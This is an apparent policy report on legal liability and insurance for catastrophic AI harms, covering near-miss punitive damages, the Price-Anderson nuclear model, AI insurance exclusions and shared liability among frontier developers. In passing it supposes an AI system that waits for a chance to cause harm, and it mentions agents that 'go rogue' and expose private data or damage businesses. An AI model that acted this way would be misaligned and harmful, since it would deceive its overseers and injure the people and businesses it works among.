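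Trout proposes a charge that does not depend on a near miss. Developers would have to join a government scheme and pay a fee for every large training run, based on how likely experts, including the developers themselves, thought various disasters were. To encourage honest answers, the scheme would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. The government could leave out a developer's own estimates when calculating that developer's fee. A system that was waiting for a chance to cause harm would cost its developer as much as any other system the experts considered equally dangerous. But the fee would rest on the same uncertain probabilities as a jury's award, without any evidence from an actual failure.

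### Constitutional limits

Weil's proposal conflicts with two parts of existing law on punitive damages. State courts generally require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless or was liable without fault would not have to pay them. State judges or legislators could change that rule, but not the second, which comes from the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive punitive award violates the Constitution's ban on states taking property without due process of law.

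In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before he bought it and hadn't told him. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court reduced to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that $2 million was still far too much. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive damages compare with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law imposes for similar conduct.

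*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the second of these tests stricter. A Utah jury had awarded a couple $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against the husband and exposed them to financial ruin. Their compensatory damages were $1 million. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards significantly above nine times compensatory damages would be constitutional. It said higher ratios could be allowed in some cases, such as when an especially egregious act causes only a small financial loss.

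Nearly every award discussed above would exceed that limit. The patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times their compensation, and Hugging Face would receive 50 times its losses. If the drug trial caused $10 million of injuries, a limit of nine times compensation would allow $90 million in punitive damages. If the chance of such an incident were 1 in 100, that amount would cover an extinction risk of only about 1 in 90 billion. The Constitution would cap the awards long before the company ran out of money.

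Weil replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone can fail to deter, which is the problem with uninsurable risks, and that some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. He told AXRP that a statute might address much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice, because companies would know in advance what they could owe. A statute could also help with the comparison to civil penalties if legislators set heavy fines for the same conduct.

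The best precedent for Weil's argument about near misses is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), which used very similar reasoning. An oil company had tried to cheat a business out of valuable royalties by bringing a false claim to its land rights. The business spent $19,000 defending itself, and the Supreme Court let it keep $10 million in punitive damages. The lead opinion took into account the much larger loss that the scheme could have caused. It quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars.

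But the man with the gun was reckless and the oil company had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil would also impose punitive damages on developers that had taken reasonable care. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) creates a more serious difficulty. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the claimant. Almost none of the potential victims of a catastrophe would be part of the lawsuit. If each patient in the drug trial could count only the risk to their own life, each could claim $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

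A statute that gave companies clear notice would not by itself remove this obstacle. Weil could argue that near-miss damages are a charge for creating a risk, not a punishment for injuring strangers, but the Supreme Court would have to accept the distinction. He has also suggested paying part of each award into an AI safety fund. That would reduce the windfall to claimants, but the company would still be paying for risks to other people.

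### Has anyone adopted the idea?

No court or legislature appears to have adopted near-miss damages for AI, and Weil thought in 2024 that courts were unlikely to do so. He noted that Shavell and his co-author A. Mitchell Polinsky, both much better known than he was, had similarly advised courts to base punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability, and courts had not followed that advice. Judges also cannot easily drop the malice requirement for AI alone, so the change would affect all of tort law.

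Legislators could allow punitive damages for near misses only in AI cases, but when they reform tort law they almost always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes AI will be an exception, because a duty to pay for harm is milder than a ban or a pause on development, which some people are already demanding. He has also suggested a California ballot initiative for parts of his plan, although he thinks strict liability would be easier to put to voters than punitive damages.

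Even campaigners for tougher liability have proposed something narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The new liability would begin at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer whose agent caused $2 million of damage but could easily have caused far more would owe nothing under the new liability.

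## Nuclear accident law as a model

Near-miss damages remain untested, but American law has dealt since 1957 with accidents too large for one company to pay for. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes operators buy insurance, spreads the cost of a major accident across the industry and limits what the industry owes in total. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and remove a barrier to private investment. Scholars now study the Act as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field.

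### Who pays after a reactor accident

In 1957, private insurers offered at most $60 million of coverage, and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from reactor owners. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the amounts as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
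| Payments after the accident | The owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above the ceiling of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses, if it acts | No fixed sum |

The average premium for the first layer was about $1.5 million per site in 2025. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until the damage from an accident exceeds the first. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. Owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, including those whose owners had nothing to do with the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the money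 would take about four years.

If damages exceed the ceiling, Congress must consider whether victims need more help, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the ceiling, partly because Congress had committed to protecting the public after a disaster.

### Directing claims to the operator

The operator's insurance and the industry's shared layer pay for a reactor accident whether the fault lies with the operator, the reactor's designer or a company that supplied a bad valve. American law still allows a victim to sue the valve maker, but the same two sources pay any damages. Many other countries let victims sue only the operator. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Act covers them.

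A single federal court can hear all the claims, and the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* says this speeds up payment. If payments would use up more than 15% of the funds, the court must approve a plan for deciding which victims to pay first.

The Act also removes most of the operator's defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release of radiation that the NRC finds has caused substantial harm outside the plant. The operator can no longer argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, but it can still argue that victims deliberately caused their own injuries or failed to limit their losses. The result is close to strict liability, though victims must still prove causation.

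### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses, and families returned several thousand dollars they hadn't spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over residents' economic losses, which ordinary negligence law often does not cover.

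According to the NRC, the insurers spent about $71 million on claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No American reactor accident has exceeded that layer, so nobody knows how well the second layer would work.

The waiver of defences was not tested either, because the NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. About 2,000 residents claimed that radiation had made them ill, but their cases failed because they lacked evidence of a harmful dose. Price-Anderson coverage paid for hotel rooms within days, while litigation over causation continued until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

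### Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable, with no cap on the amount. It also required TEPCO to have ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) in insurance or other security for the plant. Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

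TEPCO could not pay that much, and victims got their money because the state advanced it. The government created a public body to finance the compensation, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are to repay over many years, and in 2012 the government took control of TEPCO. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, however, so it has kept paying long after an American operator would have reached its limit.

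The Congressional Research Service puts the ceiling on compensation for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger a separate round of industry payments. That is little more than half of the Fukushima damages. Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but the company put off building stronger defences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that blames Japan's nuclear governance system for encouraging the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. If a company ignores a danger, the prospect of paying damages will not make it act, whether or not the law caps the amount.

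### Does the ceiling weaken care?

Critics call the American liability ceiling a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. This makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is and leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining risk, they argue. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. The industry still says it could not build new reactors without the limits.

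The ceiling weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents only when the damage would exceed $16.3 billion, but sharing the cost weakens it for smaller accidents too. In the $10 billion example, a company with one reactor pays $100 million, or 1% of the damage, whether or not it caused the accident. Without the Act, a company that caused the accident could owe the full $10 billion, up to the limit of its assets and insurance.

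Operators have other reasons to take care. A meltdown destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars, and the NRC can close a dangerous plant. Because operators share the cost of an accident, each also has a reason to worry about the others' safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. Operators must join it to get insurance from the industry's mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. In the late 1980s, an electricity company ignored INPO's warnings about its Peach Bottom plant, so INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

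Price-Anderson was probably not the main reason for this vigilance. Congress had created the shared layer in 1975, four years before INPO existed, and in 1979 an accident elsewhere could cost an owner only $5 million per reactor. Operators had more to fear from the public and regulators, who might turn against every plant after another accident at any one. Joseph Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. AI companies might feel similar pressure after a disaster, even without a law that makes them share the cost.

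### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout proposes a similar scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or other weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. Other AI accidents would stay under ordinary law.

For this narrow class, developers of frontier models would be strictly liable. Their liability would be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only against the developer. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout chooses developers because they can usually prevent such accidents at the lowest cost, especially as models become more autonomous and deployers understand them less well than developers do. Making one party liable also reduces litigation and keeps several insurers from setting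 aside money for the same accident.

He replies to the subsidy argument that a company cannot pay more than it has, so its liability already has a practical ceiling. A legal ceiling well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would make developers pay for more of the risk than they do now. In the earlier example, a $50 billion company refused a $200 million precaution that would have removed a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion harm. If the ceiling were $200 billion and the company had to insure up to it, the premium would be at least $200 million. The precaution would then pay for itself, provided the insurer could see that the risk was gone and cut the premium.

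Trout doubts that a ceiling much above $200 billion would make companies more careful. He expects it would mainly make them do less. But doing less is the right response if an activity is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Some companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, are also worth trillions of dollars, so a $200 billion ceiling would actually reduce their liability, and the objection to Price-Anderson would apply in full.

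Finding enough insurance is a more immediate problem. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI's coverage at roughly $300 million, based on press reports. A $200 billion ceiling would require more than 600 times as much. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues have since sketched a smaller scheme in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which according to CSIS would combine about $500 million of private coverage with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars above it. CSIS wants the federal government to cover losses above both layers, a firmer guarantee than victims of a reactor accident have under Price-Anderson.

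Exclusive liability can shield negligent parties from paying for harm they cause. Suppose a hospital ignores a developer's warnings and gives an agent control of its ventilators. If the resulting deaths counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the developer would pay and the hospital would owe nothing. Tran reports that Germany and Austria raised a similar objection when European countries were drafting the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty. Directing every claim to the operator simplified compensation, but it protected other parties who had been negligent.

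### Deciding which accidents qualify

A special rule for catastrophes needs a clear test for what counts as a catastrophe. CSIS recommends that legislators specify in advance the type of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event. It points to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion in coverage. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. The parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

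The Hugging Face attack would be a difficult case under Trout's definition. It caused limited harm, but a court might decide that it could easily have been catastrophic. If so, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but the statute would still have to cover purely financial loss. OpenAI would then owe compensation but no near-miss damages. Trout's inclusion of near misses makes it easier for a victim to win, while Weil's proposal also increases the amount the victim receives.

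A simple numerical threshold can fail even for reactors. Price-Anderson's shared layer applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. All six would produce 462 megawatts together, but they would fall outside the shared layer, and under current NRC rules one policy of at most $74 million could cover them all. An AI law might base its threshold on the computing power used to train a model, but that number would need frequent revision as developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

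### A ceiling that companies have to earn

Kierans and colleagues would offer a liability ceiling only to developers that meet safety standards. A federal body would certify companies that kept thorough records of their tests, their safety decisions and any unexpected abilities that they found during training. The proposal draws on several areas of law besides nuclear power:

- Nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets someone else cause harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers should likewise remain responsible for misuse of their models.
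- In medicine, a patient harmed after a doctor follows an AI system's advice may be unable to show whether the doctor or the software was at fault. Hospitals need to know how developers built and tested a system to judge when it is safe to use.
- In cybersecurity, researchers report a flaw and the software's maker issues a repair. A developer may have to retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability, and it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

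They also use aviation as a model for documentation, because aircraft software must come with records that let an auditor trace how its makers designed and tested it.

Such a ceiling could ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers. Certification would reward them for keeping records. Kierans and colleagues add that courts can already treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. One US government framework suggests that developers plan how to halt work on a system whose risks are unacceptable, but many developers appeared to have no such plan. If one of their models caused harm, a claimant could cite the lack of a plan as negligence.

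The nuclear precedent supports voluntary certification less than Kierans and colleagues suggest. They say Price-Anderson shows how liability ceilings can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. But nobody can legally run a commercial reactor without an NRC licence, so operators have to meet the standards whether or not they value the ceiling. An AI developer could decline certification. A start-up with $5 billion in assets would gain little from a promise that it would never owe more than $20 billion, so the offer would appeal least to companies that are already judgment-proof.

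### Where the comparison fails

The United States has 94 operating power reactors, each at a known address with a licensed owner. An AI model, by contrast, is software that anyone with access can copy. Price-Anderson covers accidents that follow the theft of nuclear fuel in transit, and an AI law could cover stolen models too. But unlike stolen fuel, which a thief can use in only one place, a stolen model could run on thousands of computers.

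Copying also makes it harder to choose one party to hold liable. Reactor operators are large companies with valuable plants, but the business that turns a general-purpose model into a product may be a small start-up. Tran thinks finding the right party in such a fragmented industry may be practically impossible. That is too pessimistic for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer controls it and is an obvious choice. Tran's view is more convincing for a published model that several companies have altered, and an agent with no known owner may leave nobody to hold liable.

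A reactor accident also destroys the operator's own property, which gives the operator a reason to be careful even without liability. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, its developer may lose customers but does not automatically lose the model. The developer's incentive to be careful therefore depends more on liability and regulation.

Engineers know that a reactor's fuel overheats if cooling fails, and they can calculate how likely each pump or valve is to break, but early estimates of the risk of an accident still varied greatly. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that in the 1970s insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, takes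 this as evidence that insurers can price a catastrophic risk with little data. He adds that testing an AI system to its limits is much cheaper than doing the same to a reactor.

A reactor works in much the same way for decades, so experience with it remains useful. AI developers replace their models within months, and Kierans and colleagues point out that a new model may have abilities nobody foresaw. An insurer that correctly estimated one model's risk might have to start again with the next. Tests of the new model may be cheap, but they help only with the failures that testers think to look for.

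Nuclear law also relies on geography. Radiation spreads from a known place, and investigators can measure where it went. A faulty AI agent could damage businesses in 50 countries in one afternoon, with no contaminated area to show which losses it had caused. Some harm might take years to appear. Radiation injuries can also appear late, so many countries in the Paris Convention allow 30 years for injury claims, but doctors at least know which illnesses to look for.

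International nuclear law has never fully covered damage that crosses borders. The Paris Convention provides at least €1.5 billion in compensation from operators, governments and a fund shared between countries. Until the late 1980s it was not linked to another treaty, the Vienna Convention, so victims in a country that had joined one had no automatic claim for an accident in a country that had joined the other. The Soviet Union belonged to neither and paid nothing to farmers elsewhere in Europe whose produce the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated. An AI treaty would have a similar gap if either the United States or China stayed out.

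Even after the worst reactor accident, most of a large country would be unharmed, and its government could borrow or raise taxes to pay the victims. Japan's government was able to do this after Fukushima, and the Price-Anderson Act rests on the assumption that Congress could too. An AI disaster with no geographical limit might leave no government able to pay.

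## Insurance and shared liability among AI companies

AI developers have no equivalent of the pool that nuclear operators use to share liability for accidents. When a developer's assets run out, its victims can collect only from its insurance, and many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. Legislators could require developers to buy far more insurance, or require other developers to pay the damages that a bankrupt developer cannot.

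### What existing policies cover

Most businesses hold insurance policies that weren't written with AI in mind. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this coverage "silent AI" because the policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes three kinds of policy that matter to developers. General liability insurance may pay if an agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property. Errors and omissions insurance may pay if a carelessly built agent gives a customer wrong information or writes faulty code. A few cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security flaw. American courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is unclear.

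Insurers did not design this cover for catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also cap the payout on each claim.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from product liability cover.

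The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines broadly enough to include most agents. If an engineer uses a chatbot to help design a ladder and the ladder breaks, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies. W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, proposed a broader exclusion for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could then lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved.

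CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions even when approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to. But if exclusions become common, small businesses that use AI will be unable to pay damages even for much smaller harms. They will also struggle to recover money from their suppliers. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, although those terms do not bind injured third parties.

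Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. Their policies usually cover the policyholder's own investigation and recovery costs and lost business, so a company in Hugging Face's position might be compensated without suing anyone. Coverage is less clear when a company gives an agent access to its network to repair flaws and the agent exposes private data, because there is no hacker and the agent had permission to be there. ISO said in July that it was drafting separate exclusions for AI agents.

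### Insurance written for AI

A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Armilla insures companies against underperforming models, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which specialises in agents, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL covers some risks for companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not for those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT.

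Developers face much larger claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and used its own money. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. CSIS says both companies have considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive sets money aside for claims, but the money still comes from the developer unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

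Insurers limit their cover partly because one mistake could affect many customers. A fire insurer can sell policies to 10,000 households because their homes are unlikely to burn down on the same day. But if 10,000 businesses run the same model, one flaw could harm all of them at once. Insurers also have little idea what a typical claim will cost. CSIS's examples range from C$812 for false information from Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's settlement.

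### When insurance makes companies safer

Shavell points out that a fully insured company may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more, refusing to cover dangerous practices or paying for safety research. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh moral hazard, so that insurance reduces accidents overall.

He first asks why companies without insurance take too little care. The obvious reason is that they are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay all the damages they might owe, but he finds this less important for large AI companies than he expected. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance coverage. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, though a sudden bill of that size would have bankrupted many of the start-ups he examined in 2025.

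Trout thinks other problems matter more. Developers are racing for customers, and safety research is expensive and helps their rivals. They also share a reputation, as nuclear reactor owners do, so a developer that damages it suffers only part of the harm. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer can help because it charges a premium every year, long before any disaster.

This analysis understates how serious judgment-proofness is. Trout stops at $20 billion because insurers could not cover more, but a disaster could easily exceed that. Even Alphabet might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion harm, and no available insurance policy would change that.

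Whether insurers would actually improve safety depends on four conditions.

| | Insurers do more to reduce harm | Insurers do less |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A few large companies with good data | Many small businesses or consumers |
| Risk | Rare, very large accidents with clear rules on who is liable | Deliberate misuse, harm that appears decades later, dangers nobody has thought of |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its customers | A generalist, or a company's own captive |
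| Market | One insurer, or a few | Many competitors that can copy one another's safety research |

Trout also thinks insurance works better with strict liability. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping customers win in court instead of making them safer. If a single insurer covered the whole industry, it might oppose better safety standards, because courts often judge a company's care by what its competitors do.

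The industries he compares fit this pattern fairly well. American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Studies of pollution insurance found that it reduced catastrophic leaks but sometimes made routine pollution worse. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, coped with Covid-19, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

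He concludes that insurers can price known dangers but not ones they have never considered. This supports Kovač's argument about such hazards, although governments did not foresee the lockdowns either.

### Trout's verdict on frontier AI

Trout thinks insurance could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but only if the law requires the right kind. He expects little from a law that makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover each but lets insurers exclude catastrophes and lets the largest developers use captives (insurers they own themselves).

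His preferred law would apply only to the few companies developing the most advanced models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, including the attacks on infrastructure and the biological and nuclear harms that insurers normally exclude. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a captive, meaning an insurer owned by the developer.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. At 6–10%, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million. He doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million of cover, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool, which would charge more.

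Two billion dollars would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. The main purpose is to create an organisation that has engineers, can get access to the developers and has enough at stake to inspect them properly. Trout's employer, AIUC, could profit from compulsory insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

### What happened with cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers have already failed at a similar task in cybersecurity. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use claims data to learn which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, much faster than Congress could pass laws.

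The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to improve security. Many attacks went unreported, and data on past attacks soon became useless because hackers changed their methods. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second login step while leaving it off for some old accounts. Most insurers set prices by revenue and industry, so better security did not lower a customer's premium. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

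Insurers also had a reason not to investigate attacks too closely, because a detailed report could help the victims sue the policyholder. Ramakrishnan sees the same problem with AI companies' safety tests. In 2022, the government finally passed a law so that it could itself collect reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to act sooner with AI by requiring companies to report harm and carry out audits and tests.

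Trout reads the same history more favourably. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims and related costs took up only 32.4% of American cyber premiums that year. He blames the later losses largely on the pandemic. These figures show that insurers protected themselves, which Schwarcz and Wolff do not dispute, but they are little evidence of whether customers became safer.

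Insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, even if they cannot calculate how much the safeguard is worth. A premium based on a company's size also still makes it more expensive to expand a dangerous business.

Cyber insurance's record is a good guide to the AI policies now on sale, which are small and come from competing insurers. It is less relevant to a mutual insurer owned by the handful of AI companies it covers, with billions of dollars at risk. Such a mutual could afford to test models, but its owners would be racing one another and might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. It would also have trouble with criminals who misuse models, because they adapt as hackers do.

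### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a way to raise much more money. He borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which insurers must join to do business in a state. If one insurer fails, the others pay its customers' claims up to a limit. Friedman's version would work in four steps:

1. A court finds an AI company liable for a catastrophe under ordinary law.
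2. The company pays until its insurance and assets run out.
3. A formula divides the unpaid damages among the other frontier companies according to how risky they are. It might use their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.
4. Those companies pay their shares.

Suppose there are three frontier companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder can pay $50 billion, Birch $300 billion and Cedar $100 billion. Under the formula, Birch counts as three times as risky as Cedar, so Birch pays three-quarters of any damages Alder leaves unpaid. The table shows what happens if Alder causes a disaster.

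| | $170 billion disaster, ordinary liability | $170 billion disaster, shared liability | $1 trillion disaster, shared liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder pays | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Birch pays | $0 | $90 billion | $300 billion |
| Cedar pays | $0 | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| Victims go without | $120 billion | $0 | $550 billion |

The scheme could also prevent the disaster. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $170 billion loss, and a $100 million precaution would remove the risk. Alder would not pay for it alone, because its expected loss is only $50 million. But Birch expects to lose $90 million, so if Birch contributed $60 million and Alder paid the other $40 million, both would be better off.

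The scheme does not change Alder's incentive, since Alder loses everything either way. Friedman also considers making the other companies pay sooner, because a failing company might be the one best able to prevent further harm. If they started paying after Alder had paid $20 billion, Alder's expected loss would fall to $20 million and it would have less reason to be careful. He suggests treating the other companies' payments as loans that Alder would have to repay.

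Friedman acknowledges that all this depends on courts finding Alder liable. If proof is too difficult or the law does not cover the harm, the other companies have nothing to fear.

### Would the companies police one another?

In the example, Cedar saves $30 million without contributing to the precaution, but its free-riding does little damage because Birch has enough at stake to act alone. If twelve equally risky companies shared the same $120 billion, each would expect to lose only $10 million. None would provide the missing $50 million alone, so they would need an agreement.

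Friedman expects companies to agree on audits and safety practices or to form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. Trout is less confident, because nuclear reactor owners already shared liability but organised effectively only after the Three Mile Island accident. He thinks companies respond better to premiums they pay in advance than to bills they may never receive. A mutual could charge such premiums, so the two proposals would work well together.

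Agreements between competitors can also harm the public. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under existing competition law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Companies might use a broad exemption to delay a rival's product or agree on prices, so it would be safer to limit the exemption to safety tests and information about dangers.

Shared liability would also give companies a reason to hide one another's mistakes, because evidence against one could cost them all money. When the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other reactor owners pressed the two to settle, and they did. An AI scheme would therefore need to require companies to report dangers to someone outside the industry.

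### New, foreign and open-weight developers

A new company would take on some of the risk created by its established rivals. If it had $1 billion in assets and the formula gave it 5% of Alder's unpaid $120 billion, it would owe $6 billion and go bankrupt because of Alder's accident. That risk might deter investors. Exempting small companies from these payments would help, but established companies would then have to cover disasters caused by start-ups that didn't cover theirs in return. The established companies would have good reason to lobby for rules that kept start-ups out.

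States can make insurers join guaranty associations because insurers need a licence to operate. American AI developers need no such licence, so Congress would have to make membership a condition of selling AI services in the United States. That would bring in foreign companies with American customers and assets, but not a foreign developer that only publishes a model online. Victims of a disaster caused by such a developer might get nothing unless the scheme covered them, in which case American companies would pay for damage done by a rival they could not inspect.

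A formula based on revenue would understate the danger of models with published weights, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it. Computing power is a better measure, but it does not reflect how many people have copied the model or removed its safeguards. Pressure from other companies would help only before the developer published the weights.

### How large a loss could each cover?

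Friedman uses two past disasters to illustrate the scale. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $125 billion loss | Share of a $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's largest policy | $50 million | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.24% | 0.002% |
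| Trout's proposed minimum | $2 billion | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| The most that insurers could cover for one company | $20 billion | 16% | 0.1% |
| Alder, Birch and Cedar together | $450 billion | All of it | 2.8% |

The real industry is richer than the one in the example. In 2025, Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, so together they might be able to pay about $1 trillion. But a catastrophe caused by AI would probably destroy much of the value of AI companies, so less money could be available when victims needed it. The government might also rescue companies it considered vital to the economy or national security. Companies that expected a rescue would have less reason to watch one another.

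Shared liability can still encourage care when the loss is larger than the industry can pay. If Alder had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, the three companies would expect to lose $450 million between them. They would gain by jointly buying a $200 million precaution that Alder would not buy alone. But they would not buy a $600 million precaution, even though the expected harm to society is $1 billion.

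Victims and taxpayers would have to bear nearly all of a $16 trillion loss. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters would also make extinction less likely, which is plausible for better containment and security. But neither an insurer nor a rival company has a financial reason to pay for a precaution that only prevents losses beyond what it could owe.

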